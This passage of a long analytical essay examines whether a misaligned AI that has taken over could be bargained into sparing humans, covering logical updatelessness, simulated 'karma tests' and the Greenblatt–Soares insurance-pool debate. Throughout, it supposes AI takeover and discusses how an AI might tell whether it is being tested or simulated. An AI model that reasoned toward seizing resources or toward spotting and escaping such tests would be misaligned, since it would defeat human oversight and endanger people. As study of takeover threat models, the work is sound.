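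He guessed that even if survivors used the resources of whole stars on the problem, they would still have more than 50 bits of uncertainty that the physics itself does not contain. Each bit halves the amount that reaches a real AI. If one branch in a billion survives, that adds 30 bits, so the total is at least 80 and the survivors can't get a star in exchange. He thought it could easily be 1,000 bits.

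Matolcsi proposed a bet on this, and while the two were settling the terms, Soares conceded that survivors don't need to reconstruct the exact AIs that won elsewhere. They could wait until an alien species in their own part of the universe was about to release a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample, since it is certainly real. They could also run convincing simulations of AIs that never existed. A real AI would still have reason to accept the bargain, as long as it could not tell whether it was simulated and could not predict that simulated AIs would have different goals from real ones. AIs as a group would control more of reality this way, so each can expect to gain.

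Another commenter argued that an ideal reasoner could tell a simulation from a real world, because most simulations of merely plausible worlds would contain something that no real world does. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice, and that simulators who failed to do so could get much less in a bargain. He thought this mattered little, since survivors could still make deals with real AIs built by nearby aliens. His concession removes an extra penalty on *q* but does not increase the weight of the branches in which anyone survives.

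### Choosing at random

Humans could try to turn uncertainty about facts into outcomes that differ across quantum branches. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* illustrates the difference with ten identical universes. In each, you are tied to a trolley track and can reach two buttons. Button A does the same thing in every universe, and you think there is a 10 percent chance that it stops the trolley. Button B uses a quantum random number generator and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one universe. Your chance of survival is 10 percent with either button, but with A there is a 90 percent chance that you die in every universe, while B guarantees that you survive in one.

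If stopping the trolley stands for keeping control of AI, the winning AI's decision can depend on which button people pressed. Take an AI whose prior leaves open only which universe it is in. If everyone pressed A and it failed, *q* is zero and the AI takes the Earth. If everyone pressed B, *q* is 0.1, which is just enough for Matolcsi's ten planets, and the AI spares the humans in the nine universes where B failed. For an AI whose prior also leaves open whether A would work, *q* is 0.1 in both cases.

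A follow-up to Matolcsi's post, published in May 2025, asked whether civilisations should randomise their strategies if a surviving civilisation can rescue the others. Its author suggested drawing a random number on a date fixed in advance. If it was above the 95th percentile, people would argue less and act more urgently on the advice of Soares and Yudkowsky, who are extremely pessimistic about AI. That would guarantee that about 5 percent of branches try their strategy, even if everyone would otherwise have chosen another. The author expects this to make it more likely that somebody survives, but concedes that a total utilitarian might object because it lowers the expected number of happy lives.

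The proposal helps most if some available strategy would work and people don't know which. Suppose the pessimists' strategy would succeed wherever people tried it, and every other strategy would fail. Without the draw, people might fail in every branch. With the draw, *q* is about 0.05 even for an AI that disregards only which branch it is in. On Greenblatt's figures, that AI would spare humans.

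Drawing a strategy at random helps much less if the outcome no longer depends on anything people choose. A commenter on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, which discusses a similar plan, observed that if a branch's fate is already determined, its chance of extinction is either zero or one and the argument for splitting fails. The commenter added that quantum randomness is extremely common, so branches differ without special equipment. A deliberate draw therefore helps only if ordinary chance would have left everyone following the same strategy. If no strategy can work, every branch fails whichever one it draws.

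### When nobody can pay

The three kinds of fact also differ in whether there are any humans to keep the other side of the bargain. If the AI won by quantum chance and many-worlds is right, those humans exist in other branches, and an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere would get more paperclips from the bargain. If it won because its makers were incompetent, more competent humans may exist in branches that split off long ago, or in distant regions if the universe is large enough. If no civilisation like ours could ever solve alignment, no such humans exist in any branch or region, however large the universe is.

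In practice, the last case is rarely absolute. People who could not solve alignment by reasoning might still build an aligned AI by luck, which would leave a few surviving branches with very little weight. For the bargain, this is almost the same as having no surviving branches. Aliens who found alignment easier could still make an offer, which raises the question of insurance shared among civilisations, but the humans of the original bargain could not.

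Matolcsi also suggests that simulators could tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it wrongly concludes humans had almost no chance. A real AI that reached this conclusion could then never be sure that nobody had tampered with its own reasoning. He was unsure whether interfering with a mind in this way would be ethical. The tactic would also work only while the AI had some real doubt that alignment was impossible for humans. An AI certain of the impossibility would also be certain that no victorious humans exist to do the tampering.

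One commenter said the bargain needs neither simulations nor a multiverse, as long as the AI is updateless and has a reasonable prior. Matolcsi deferred to this view and accepted that the possible worlds in the prior don't have to "actually exist". Another commenter said he cares only about the real world and would be making a mistake if he acted as though he cared about worlds that don't exist. An AI with preferences like his could still trade with other branches if it counted them as part of the real world, but it would give up nothing for humans who don't exist anywhere.

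If mathematics made alignment unsolvable, an AI has a reason to spare humans only if it keeps giving weight to worlds where alignment was solvable, even after working out that no such worlds are possible. On Matolcsi's figures, the AI gives up one real planet and would receive ten only in a world where mathematics is different, so these impossible worlds must make up more than 9 percent of its prior.

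## Whether an AI can set aside facts it has already worked out

A logically updateless AI chooses its policy as if certain logical facts were still unknown, even though it has computed them. Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin in his earlier puzzle with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay when it is even.

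Before computing the digit, you would put the odds at about one half, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin. But the digit is even in every branch, so no version of you collects the $10,000. Nesov thinks this makes no difference, and he rejects the intuition that a coin could have landed either way while a mathematical truth could not. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) likewise holds that an agent too "stupid" to compute the digit should agree to pay, but an agent that has already computed it is a harder case.

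*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason why such an agent might still pay. Suppose an AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi, and it writes a program to face Omega on its behalf. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit. Deciding whether the program should pay when asked amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi takes that bet, so it writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. An AI that rewrites itself, instead of writing a separate program, has the same reason to commit its later self to paying.

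An ordinary prior cannot express the ignorance this requires. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain that probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if one statement implies another, the implied statement is at least as probable. In standard logic, any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies every true mathematical statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. It must assign probability 1 to every mathematical truth and 0 to every mathematical falsehood before it has done any thinking.

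If mathematics rules out success at alignment for any civilisation like ours, then every ordinary prior makes *q* zero, however little evidence it contains.

### Choosing a policy before the answer is known

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to unproved statements. They call it a logical inductor and explain it as a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability the inductor assigns to the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The only requirement on the prices is, roughly, that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

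If a price ignored an obvious pattern forever, some trader could make unlimited profits. The prices therefore come to reflect patterns, often long before anyone could prove the sentences being traded. If nobody can quickly predict distant digits of pi, a share in "the *n*th digit is a 7" ends up trading at about 10 cents for large *n*.

Abram Demski used this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) to build an agent that is partly updateless about logic. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses that early day's prices to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes a much later day's prices as input and returns an action. The agent then computes until the later day and takes the action its chosen policy returns. The later computation can affect the action but not the choice of policy. In Nesov's puzzle, this agent pays as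 long as the digit was too hard to compute by the early day.

An example shows what goes wrong if that day is badly chosen. Suppose there is another being, Sigma, who is as reliable as Omega. Sigma asks for $100 because 91 is not prime, and would have given $10,000 to an agent disposed to pay if 91 had been prime.

| When the agent chooses its policy | Probability that 91 is prime | Probability that the digit is odd | Policy it chooses |
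|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pay both |
| Day 100 | 0 | 0.5 | Pay Omega, refuse Sigma |
| Day 10,000 | 0 | 0 | Refuse both |

On day 1 the agent has not yet noticed that 91 is 7 times 13, so both offers look worth $4,950. By day 10,000 it knows the digit, and paying Omega looks as pointless as paying Sigma. If it chose even earlier than day 1, it might not have worked out that $10,000 is more than $100, so its choice would be nearly arbitrary. Most people who favour paying Omega would want the agent to choose on day 100. But it was just as impossible for the digit to be odd as for 91 to be prime, and the two facts differ only in how long they take to compute.

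Demski accepts that this is a real trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay on easier logical coins must also take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls his own method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how early to choose. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use the earliest prices only to decide how to choose its policy from an intermediate day's prices. Demski thought it would be better to follow human intuitions about which facts to set aside, because an AI that sets aside too much may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss valuable cooperation with agents elsewhere.

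Martín Soto answered Ngo that intermediate days help in particular cases but don't solve the general problem, because decisions made on the earliest day are still silly. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought it all through, and so updated on it, or if it was lucky with its prior. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the start and deciding immediately what to do about each one. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging.

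In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto agrees that an agent that only wants to do well by a given prior should be updateless. But he expects such agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they can get stuck with a bad prior. An AI that settled its policy on day 1 would keep paying Sigma forever.

By 2019 Demski had become more doubtful. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (UDT is updateless decision theory) points out that thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid. The agent could adopt a policy of waiting until it knows more, but it will see that it should wait only if its early beliefs are good enough to reflect how bad they are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the beliefs an inductor forms after little computation. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless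 about observations but no longer thought it made sense for logic, and he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

Scott Garrabrant suggests a reason for the difference in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). An agent that only makes observations is as clever at the start as it will ever be, so it can list in advance what to do in every situation, and its later self can follow the list without thinking. An agent that learns logic becomes cleverer over time, so the early agent can't write the list. It has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, and arrange for that agent to keep pursuing the early agent's goals.

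Garrabrant groups this with the problem humans face when they direct an AI more capable than they are. An early AI's policy of sparing humans would likewise have to be carried out by a far more capable successor. The early AI may take "sparing humans" to mean letting them live freely on Earth, while the successor may find an arrangement that fits the wording but uses fewer resources. So an AI that reliably keeps logically updateless bargains has already solved something close to the alignment problem for itself.

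### Whether alignment is like a digit of pi

Let *A* be the sentence "civilisations like this one fail at alignment in every branch". Suppose again that if *A* is false, the makers are competent half the time and competent makers succeed in 90 percent of branches. Then *q* is 0.45 times the probability that *A* is false. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one persuades the AI only if it gives *A* a probability below about 80 percent on the day it chooses its policy. With Greenblatt's more generous figures, a probability below about 98 percent is enough.

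That day's prices also have to be good enough to evaluate the bargain. The AI needs to know roughly what humans are, what they would bargain for, what it would give up by sparing them and how well they could judge its conduct. If it can learn all this without learning *A*, there is a day when it understands the offer and would still accept it. This is easy when *A* is about a sufficiently distant digit of pi, because an agent can learn nearly everything else first.

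One of Nesov's readers asked whether he would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, and how anyone would compute what happens if 0 is odd. Nesov replied that the digit is independent of most of what you know, so you can trace all its effects on your reasoning to one calculation. He said that whether 1 is even is much more "pervasive" and that an agent would find it far harder to change in its own mind, but he still expected the idea to extend to such facts.

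*A* seems to fall between these cases. Arithmetic and astronomy do not depend on it, and an AI can estimate how many galaxies a year's delay would put out of reach without any view on alignment. *A* probably has no short proof either, because proving it would mean showing that every method our civilisation might plausibly have tried, including those found by luck, would fail.

On the other hand, some of what the AI needs to know is close to alignment research. Humans who won have to judge what a defeated AI would have done, and reading an AI's goals is a large part of alignment. Where humans won because they had this skill, it also helps the bargain. But without studying alignment, which it is supposed to leave open, the AI has trouble estimating how good their judgement would be. It also has a practical reason to study alignment, because an AI that builds more capable successors has to make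 sure they share its goals.

The AI's own existence is also evidence. Demski's post includes a puzzle about an agent whose creator ran it only after predicting that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Demski's method makes the agent plant them only if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. He notes that it might seem quite reasonable to give the agent facts about itself, or sense-data, from which it could immediately infer its existence. A misaligned AI that knows what it wants and what its makers wanted has similar evidence about *A*.

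That evidence is fairly weak by itself. Suppose *A* started at 60 cents, and the AI counts its victory as evidence about *A* but otherwise keeps human-win worlds in its prior. *A* then rises to 73 cents and *q* falls from 0.18 to 0.12, which is still high enough for Matolcsi's offer. Studying why its makers failed could lower *q* much further.

Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner without better information to judge a claim by how often similar claims are true. This is easy for the claim that a digit of pi is odd, since half of all digits are odd, but it is hard to say which claims are similar to *A*. *A* looks unlikely if one counts difficult engineering problems that people eventually solved, but it may look nearly certain if one counts attempts to control something more capable than oneself. An early inductor could price *A* at 30 cents or 99 cents, and neither price would show that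 the inductor was malfunctioning, because its early prices come with almost no guarantees.

People have already been in a suitable state of knowledge, which is the best evidence that one exists. In 2024, Matolcsi, Greenblatt and Soares understood the bargain well enough to argue about its terms quantitatively, but none of them could prove or refute *A*. An AI that fixed its policy in a similar state would not have to forget anything later, but one that became updateless only after understanding why alignment fails would have to reconstruct its former ignorance.

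### Reasoning from a false premise

To reconstruct that ignorance, the AI has to ask what would have happened if *A* were false, while knowing that *A* is true and could not have been false. Philosophers call a claim whose "if" part is impossible a counterpossible. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI that has proved *A* and then supposes it false can validly derive both that the humans would have given up ten planets and that they would have given up nothing.

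*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how this can make a decision procedure recommend the wrong policy. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. Suppose that choosing High, Med or Low gives 3, 2 or 1 respectively, and that the procedure is applied to a program that always chooses Low. The procedure can prove that the program does not choose Med, so it can prove anything from the supposition that the program does, including that the outcome is 3. It may then recommend Med as the best policy, although High is better.

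The problem is less severe for an agent reasoning about its own choice, which it cannot prove in advance. But Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general theory, and they were unsure whether it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic fail when a program outputs something it doesn't output. They thought a better account of logical uncertainty might help. Logical induction, published the following year, does help an agent that has not yet found the contradiction, because the agent can still treat "*A* is false" as uncertain and assign it a probability. It no longer helps once the agent has proved *A*.

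It is also unclear how much else to change along with the false premise. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals?* asks what an agent should imagine when it considers betraying its partner in a prisoner's dilemma. It might imagine that only its exact copies do the same, or that everyone who reasons in a similar way does, including prehistoric humans, who would then have died out and left no people in the world. The same difficulty arises in imagining a world where alignment is easy. Everything else might be the same except that the makers' methods worked, or learning systems might behave so differently that nobody ever builds an AI that wants paperclips, and the humans have nobody to reward.

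Nesov's answer was to make the smallest possible change. If the agent's program contains a step that computes the digit, Omega replaces that step with the other answer and runs the rest unchanged. The altered program contains no contradiction. One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were different, because the result depends on how Omega makes the replacement. There is an objective answer to what you would do if you were *told* that the digit was different, since Omega can give your program that input.

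*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that Omega could not cleanly replace a digit of pi in a sufficiently advanced logical inductor. The inductor's traders compute pi in every way they can, using familiar algorithms, algorithms nobody has invented yet, and encrypted calculations. Some check their own work and report an error if anyone has altered it. To change one digit without leaving a trace, Omega would have to change everything connected to that digit, and eventually all of mathematics.

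If Omega changes only the obvious calculations, it rewards agents for how they happen to compute. An agent that calculates the digit by a method Omega overlooks still gets the true digit in Omega's altered version of events. It notices that something is wrong and pays, because it thinks paying costs nothing in a world that isn't real. An agent that uses an ordinary method believes the altered digit and refuses. Omega gives the prize to the first agent, although both would refuse to pay if the digit really had gone against them. The post concludes that these puzzles have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

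### What the winning humans would have to test

In the bargain, humans are the predictor, and their calculation is whatever they do to judge how the AI would have behaved. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which the details of the predictor's calculation matter. A predictor called Omega asks an agent for $1 if a random bit is 0. If the bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had the bit been 0. The agent may first look at a clue that matches the bit 75 percent of the time. Paying whatever the clue shows is worth 50 cents on average. If Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it works out what the agent would have done, the agent should look and pay only if the clue points to 1, which is worth 62.5 cents on average. If Omega would change the clue along with the bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

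In general, an agent gains by using any fact that the predictor holds fixed. This is related to Soares's argument, based on the value of information, against agreements made in ignorance. For the AI, the difficulty of alignment may well be such a fact. Humans who won know that alignment was feasible. When they ask what the AI would have done if it had won, they will naturally imagine worse luck or less competent makers, but keep the mathematical facts the same. The AI then does best by sparing humans if it finds that alignment was feasible and taking everything if it finds that alignment wasn't feasible.

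As before, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is feasible. The prior assigns probability 0.18 to humans winning, 0.22 to the AI winning although alignment was feasible, and 0.6 to the AI winning because alignment was infeasible. The humans predict perfectly and give ten planets in return for one. The table shows each policy's expected gain in planets, compared with always taking everything.

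| What the AI does after winning | Humans test only its conduct where alignment was feasible | Humans also test its conduct after it concludes alignment was infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Spares humans either way | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spares humans only if alignment was feasible | 1.58 | −0.22 |

So an updateless AI whose prior is highly uncertain about the mathematics can still take the Earth wherever alignment was infeasible. It spares humans there only if it expects the winners in other possible worlds to run the stricter test. Those winners would have little obvious reason to run it, since they would be giving up resources to protect people in a world they know to be impossible. They would have to be logically updateless themselves, or value that protection for some other reason.

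*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, posted in April 2025, proposes something like the stricter test. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit simulated minds so that they never think about certain parts of mathematics and believe false mathematics instead. Whenever a simulated mind notices an inconsistency, the simulators rewind it and make another edit. They could thus convince an AI that "aligning superintelligent AI is very hard" is a truth of logic, and later reward it if it treated weaker beings kindly. In a narrower version, close to the tampering Matolcsi had suggested, they change only the AI's view of how likely it was to take over. The post's author hopes that a real AI would give up a billionth of the universe to be safe, even after apparently proving that humans lose everywhere. That is more than Greenblatt thought an AI would have to give up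 to leave people alive.

A commenter doubted that humans would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to fool every part of its thinking. The author answered that humans could wait until they had an aligned superintelligence to run the tests, and that the minds being tested need not be superintelligent. The second point weakens the proposal, because an AI that knows the tests work only on lesser minds can conclude that it is not being tested.

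Matolcsi objected that an AI that distrusts logic itself cannot tell who might be testing it. For example, the simulators could be crystal people who care very much that nobody breaks rocks. The author suggested that the AI be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for them. Matolcsi replied that this seems a natural guess to us partly because it is a simple rule, and he was not sure that simpler guesses are more probable where mathematics works differently. He had no idea how to please beings in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. The author conceded that nobody can properly imagine such a world, because the reasoning this would take relies on 2 + 2 being 4.

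Matolcsi thought the narrower version could work, though he wondered whether it still makes sense to talk about "humans" in a simulation with different logic. He agreed that these trades are worth trying eventually, after easier bargains between nearby branches. But he saw "a decent chance" that they would not work at all.

An AI that spares humans because it fears a karma test doubts what it worked out rather than setting it aside, and an updating AI can have the same doubt. Even a very small doubt can be enough. If sparing humans means giving up a billionth of a universe and the simulators would give the AI a whole universe in return, the AI accepts once it thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-billion chance that it is being tested and has correctly guessed what the testers want.

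## The Greenblatt–Soares dispute over agreements made in ignorance

In the 2024 discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt and Soares argued over whether civilisations that might each lose to a misaligned AI could insure one another before they knew which of them would lose, and whether the lucky ones would have any reason to honour the agreement once they knew the outcome. An AI that defeated humanity would face a similar decision, since its bargain with humans also looked good only before it knew it had won.

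The dispute grew out of Greenblatt's estimate of the resources others might spend to save us. He supposed that evolved life ends up controlling 1 percent of reality and spends a millionth of its resources on saving other species from their AIs. That comes to one part in 100 million of all resources, which he thought would achieve a lot. Some of those spending would be altruists, and others would be updateless reasoners protecting themselves. Soares had no objection to the 1 percent for evolved life in general but thought it far too high for humanity. He doubted that, if our civilisation fails, humans survive in anything like 1 percent of the branches that split off over the last 12,000 years. He also expected survivors to spend their resources on those most like themselves, and he saw no updateless reason for anyone to save particularly foolish aliens.

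Greenblatt partly gave way, agreeing that the case for saving one's own civilisation, or a similar one, is clearer. But he thought there was an updateless reason to include strangers. If you reason from the views you held before you learned anything about the risk from AI, you care a great deal about not dying and don't know how competent your civilisation will prove to be. Aliens in the same state of knowledge don't know how competent theirs will be either. So you all agree that whoever survives will spend at least a thousandth of their resources on rescuing those who don't, provided they would have done the same. If some of the aliens then turn out to be competent and you do not, they give your AI resources in exchange for sparing you.

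Greenblatt assumed that a reasoner in this position has not deduced every logical consequence of what it has seen. He wasn't sure exactly how the argument would work, and he wasn't urging anyone to adopt the scheme.

### Three planets

He described a universe containing three planets with intelligent life and nothing else of interest. The planets have equal weight. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of losing to its own AI, and everyone knows this. The inhabitants of each planet would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Because they share a universe, any survivors will eventually be able to meet the AIs that took the other planets and hand over the resources directly.

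All three planets fail with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so with probability 7/8 at least one survives and can rescue the rest. The agreement therefore cuts the risk of death for the people of a given planet from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

Under the agreement, a planet gives up resources only if it survives and at least one other fails, which happens 3/8 of the time, so on average it gives up less than 0.04 percent of its resources. The AIs receive least when only one planet survives and divides its thousandth between two of them, giving each a two-thousandth. That is still 5,000 times the ten-millionth that Greenblatt gave as his higher estimate of what an AI would need.

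In this example, only the survivors have to be updateless, because they keep their side of the bargain after learning that they are safe. The AIs could be ordinary updating agents, because an AI that has just taken over its planet still thinks there is a 75 percent chance that somebody survived on at least one of the other two. Any survivors would be real neighbours with resources of their own.

### The smoker who wants insurance

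Soares agreed that the planets would make this deal if they had no other options. He objected that the competent ones can think a little longer and get a better estimate of their own risk. He compared the proposal to a cancer insurance pool, which wouldn't admit a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. People may donate to the man's medical fund, but then he is relying on charity.

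In this analogy, smoking represents a civilisation's incompetence, and the tumour represents the AI that is about to kill it. The smoker might plead that before the others felt their own throats, they didn't know who had a tumour and would all have wanted to join an agreement to help whoever did, so they should honour that wish and help him now. Soares thought the others could correctly reply that they don't smoke.

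Greenblatt answered that updateless decision theory was intended for exactly this situation. An agent facing counterfactual mugging also wishes it could leave the deal once it has seen the coin. He suggested a version with the 20th digit of pi, which anybody could look up, and argued that everyone would want to make the deal before looking. He then changed the planets example so that each planet puts its risk at 50 percent for now, but could think for a while and find out whether it is 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. He claimed that all of them would rather join now than think first.

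Suppose there are very many such planets. If they all join before thinking, about half survive, and each survivor has roughly one failed planet to rescue, so it can offer that planet's AI a thousandth of its resources. If they think first, the safe half drops out, and only one in ten million of the remaining planets survives. If each of these survivors gives a thousandth of its resources, each failed planet's AI gets about one ten-billionth of a planet's resources, a tenth of the smallest share Greenblatt thought an AI would need. By thinking first, a planet therefore keeps an extra two-thousandth of its resources on average but gives up a one-half chance of being rescued.

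As for the smoker, Greenblatt said he would want to join the pool at age ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people, each with a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. Any ten-year-old who commits to giving up a millionth of that fortune gets very good health insurance in case the fortune never comes. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, each rich person contributes 100,000 of them, or about 11,000 for each person who missed out. In reality, people do sometimes buy life insurance young for this reason. Greenblatt attributed the lack of more general schemes to irrationality, legal problems and adverse selection, the tendency of people at high risk to join a pool and people at low risk to stay out.

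But the ten-year-old makes a commitment, whereas the civilisations never met or agreed to anything. Greenblatt's answer to the smoker works only for agents who will keep an agreement because they would have made it.

### Counterfactuals without labels

Soares thinks it is a common misconception that logical decision theory has anything to do with commitments made in ignorance, so he didn't object that no agreement exists. He explained this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which you are dying in the desert and a driver who can read your intentions will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. At the cash machine, an updating agent sees no reason to pay. Soares says he pays because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert, and not because he committed to it earlier. His counterfactuals, meaning his picture of what would happen if he acted otherwise,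 are the same whenever he considers them.

Greenblatt agreed. He talks about what people would have committed to because that is easier to follow, though he accepts that this isn't the true account.

On this theory, survivors can have good reason to give up resources to save those who would otherwise die. Soares expects that some competent civilisations will study the points where their own history could have gone wrong, look for whoever has the power to save those branches, and give them resources in return for doing so. Nothing in these civilisations' counterfactuals marks one branch as the real one. They prefer a multiverse in which everyone lives with slightly less to one in which the survivors keep everything and the others die.

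The two men agreed on much of the theory, but Soares thought our offer was a poor one. We can't see these civilisations, and we don't know how to make our behaviour depend on whether they pay. If they want to save some dead civilisation, they could recreate one at random without paying any AI. They might also have better uses for an insurance budget, such as guarding against a small group of rogues at home who could launch an AI before it was ready. They could work out what that AI would want and make it an offer directly. Soares guessed that there are many options like this, and that they would use up the whole budget before decision theory gave anyone a reason to consider us, though someone could still help us out of charity.

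Matolcsi had claimed that our own willingness to pay is part of what saves us, because it is evidence that luckier civilisations are willing too. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were that big and strong. Soares's point was that the child and the fireman may make decisions in a slightly similar way, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilisation that split from ours long ago, but rejected it for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions would be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

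### Paying someone to ignore a fact

Soares admitted that nobody has a good account of logical updatelessness, but he suggested a way to think about such bargains without asking what happens in impossible worlds. The predictor can offer to pay you for making a decision that doesn't depend on some fact X, even if you learn X before deciding. You should then ask whether the payment is larger than the value of information, which is how much better you would expect to do if you could use X. Your reasoning about that question can't depend on X either.

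Nesov's bet on a digit of pi passes this test. Using the digit would save you $100 half the time, or $50 on average. Ignoring it would get you $10,000 from Omega half the time, or $5,000 on average, which is $4,950 more.

Soares thought you might be fine with a bargain that depends on a late digit of pi, so long as you could tell that nobody had picked the digit to trick you. If the bargain depends on something tightly bound up with your basic ability to reason, he thought you should probably refuse. He put a civilisation's competence in the second group, and explained why by describing Greenblatt's pool as an insurance policy. You give up a millionth of your resources, and if you release a misaligned AI that is willing to trade, the surviving members give it a share of what they have collected. The policy is valid only if your reasoning for joining doesn't depend on how competent your civilisation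 is and isn't particularly skilled. He said this looked like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print, and that a competent civilisation would rightly suspect us of trying to cheat it. To persuade it, we would have to offer more than it gains from being able to think competently. He did not claim that his argument was conclusive.

In the planets example, Soares's argument depends heavily on better insurance being available elsewhere. If knowing its own competence only lets a safe planet skip its contribution, the knowledge is worth at most a two-thousandth of the planet's resources, and a one-half chance of rescue is worth far more to anyone who badly wants to live. Soares therefore needs the knowledge to help the planet find a better policy as well. Even then, the planet could have both, because a rescue pool that takes a thousandth or a millionth of its resources leaves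 nearly everything for other insurance. The alternatives are a reason to refuse the pool only if the total a civilisation will set aside for insurance is tiny.

James Faville, another commenter, questioned whether competence is so closely tied to reasoning. Humans can't yet make their decisions depend on those of aliens or rescue anybody, so the friendly AI that a surviving civilisation builds would be the one to keep the agreement. That AI can reason well whether or not its makers were competent, so it could ignore their competence without reasoning worse. He suggested that it could consider every physical fact about another civilisation's history and set aside only some of the logical facts about which sorts of civilisation succeed, which he thought was much like setting aside a digit of pi. His reply answers the charge that the policy requires bad reasoning, but a friendly AI would also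 be very good at finding other uses for the resources it would give up.

### Who would be in the pool

Soares also doubted that the other members of the pool would have enough resources to help. He expected nearly everyone willing to accept such a deal to be about as badly off as we are, and to bring far more doomed branches than saved ones. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect a better-off pool.

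Greenblatt proposed a pool of only those civilisations that Soares would consider about as competent as ours, so nobody would need to trick a more competent one into joining. As he understood it, Soares put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85 percent. That leaves a 15 percent chance that we keep control and help rescue others, whereas Soares seemed to assume that we could only be rescued. Greenblatt added that we wouldn't have to settle any details now, as long as we choose well in the worlds where we survive.

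The argument then depends on how closely the failures are correlated, and Greenblatt's three-planet example assumes they are independent. Suppose instead that, with probability *k*, some shared fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, decides all three outcomes together, with success and failure equally likely. Otherwise the planets succeed or fail independently.

| *k* | Chance that at least one planet survives | A planet's risk of dying, with the pool | Reduction from 50% |
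|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 37.5 points |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 18.8 points |
| 0.9 | 53.8% | 46.3% | 3.8 points |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Each planet still fails half the time in every row. In the last row no planet ever helps another, because either all of them are safe or none survive to help. Adding more planets doesn't solve this. With a thousand planets and *k* at 0.5, the shared fact still causes all of them to fail a quarter of the time.

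Greenblatt expected Soares to think that takeovers are highly correlated, but argued that the correlation would have to be almost total for the pool to fail. Even in the worst tenth of the cases where we lose, he thought that at least 0.1 percent of similar-looking civilisations would very probably keep control, which should easily be enough to bail out the rest. He assumed that civilisations with more weight are not much more likely to be taken over. He put our own risk of takeover at 35 percent and guessed that 30 percent of civilisations in our position keep control even in those worst cases, though he hadn't thought about the numbers very carefully.

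If one civilisation in a thousand survives, it has 999 others to rescue. If it gives a thousandth of its resources, it can offer each of their AIs about a millionth, ten times Greenblatt's higher estimate of what an AI would require. If it gives a millionth, each AI gets about a billionth, which just meets his lower estimate. Soares used the smaller contribution when he summarised the argument, and allowed another factor of a thousand for distance, transaction costs and rival offers, which leaves a trillionth. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies lost to delay, a trillionth makes up for less than two days' delay, so it might be enough for an AI to scan people's brains but probably not for it to work around them on Earth. Greenblatt thought the summary was reasonable.

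Soares still saw a decent chance that the failures were "hypercorrelated". Much of his expectation that we die came from worlds where a far more competent civilisation could handle the problem but Earth comes nowhere near. In those worlds, pooling with aliens who look as doomed as we do would be little better than pooling with other human branches, whose survivors may, by his earlier argument, have less than one part in 2^75 of the weight. He also worried that the deal would have to beat whatever else the AI could get for us, and that alien rescuers might buy the wrong thing. They might give every person freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many humans would not survive. He expected any insurance payment to be small compared with the chance that nearby aliens buy our recorded minds or that some coalition saves us out of kindness.

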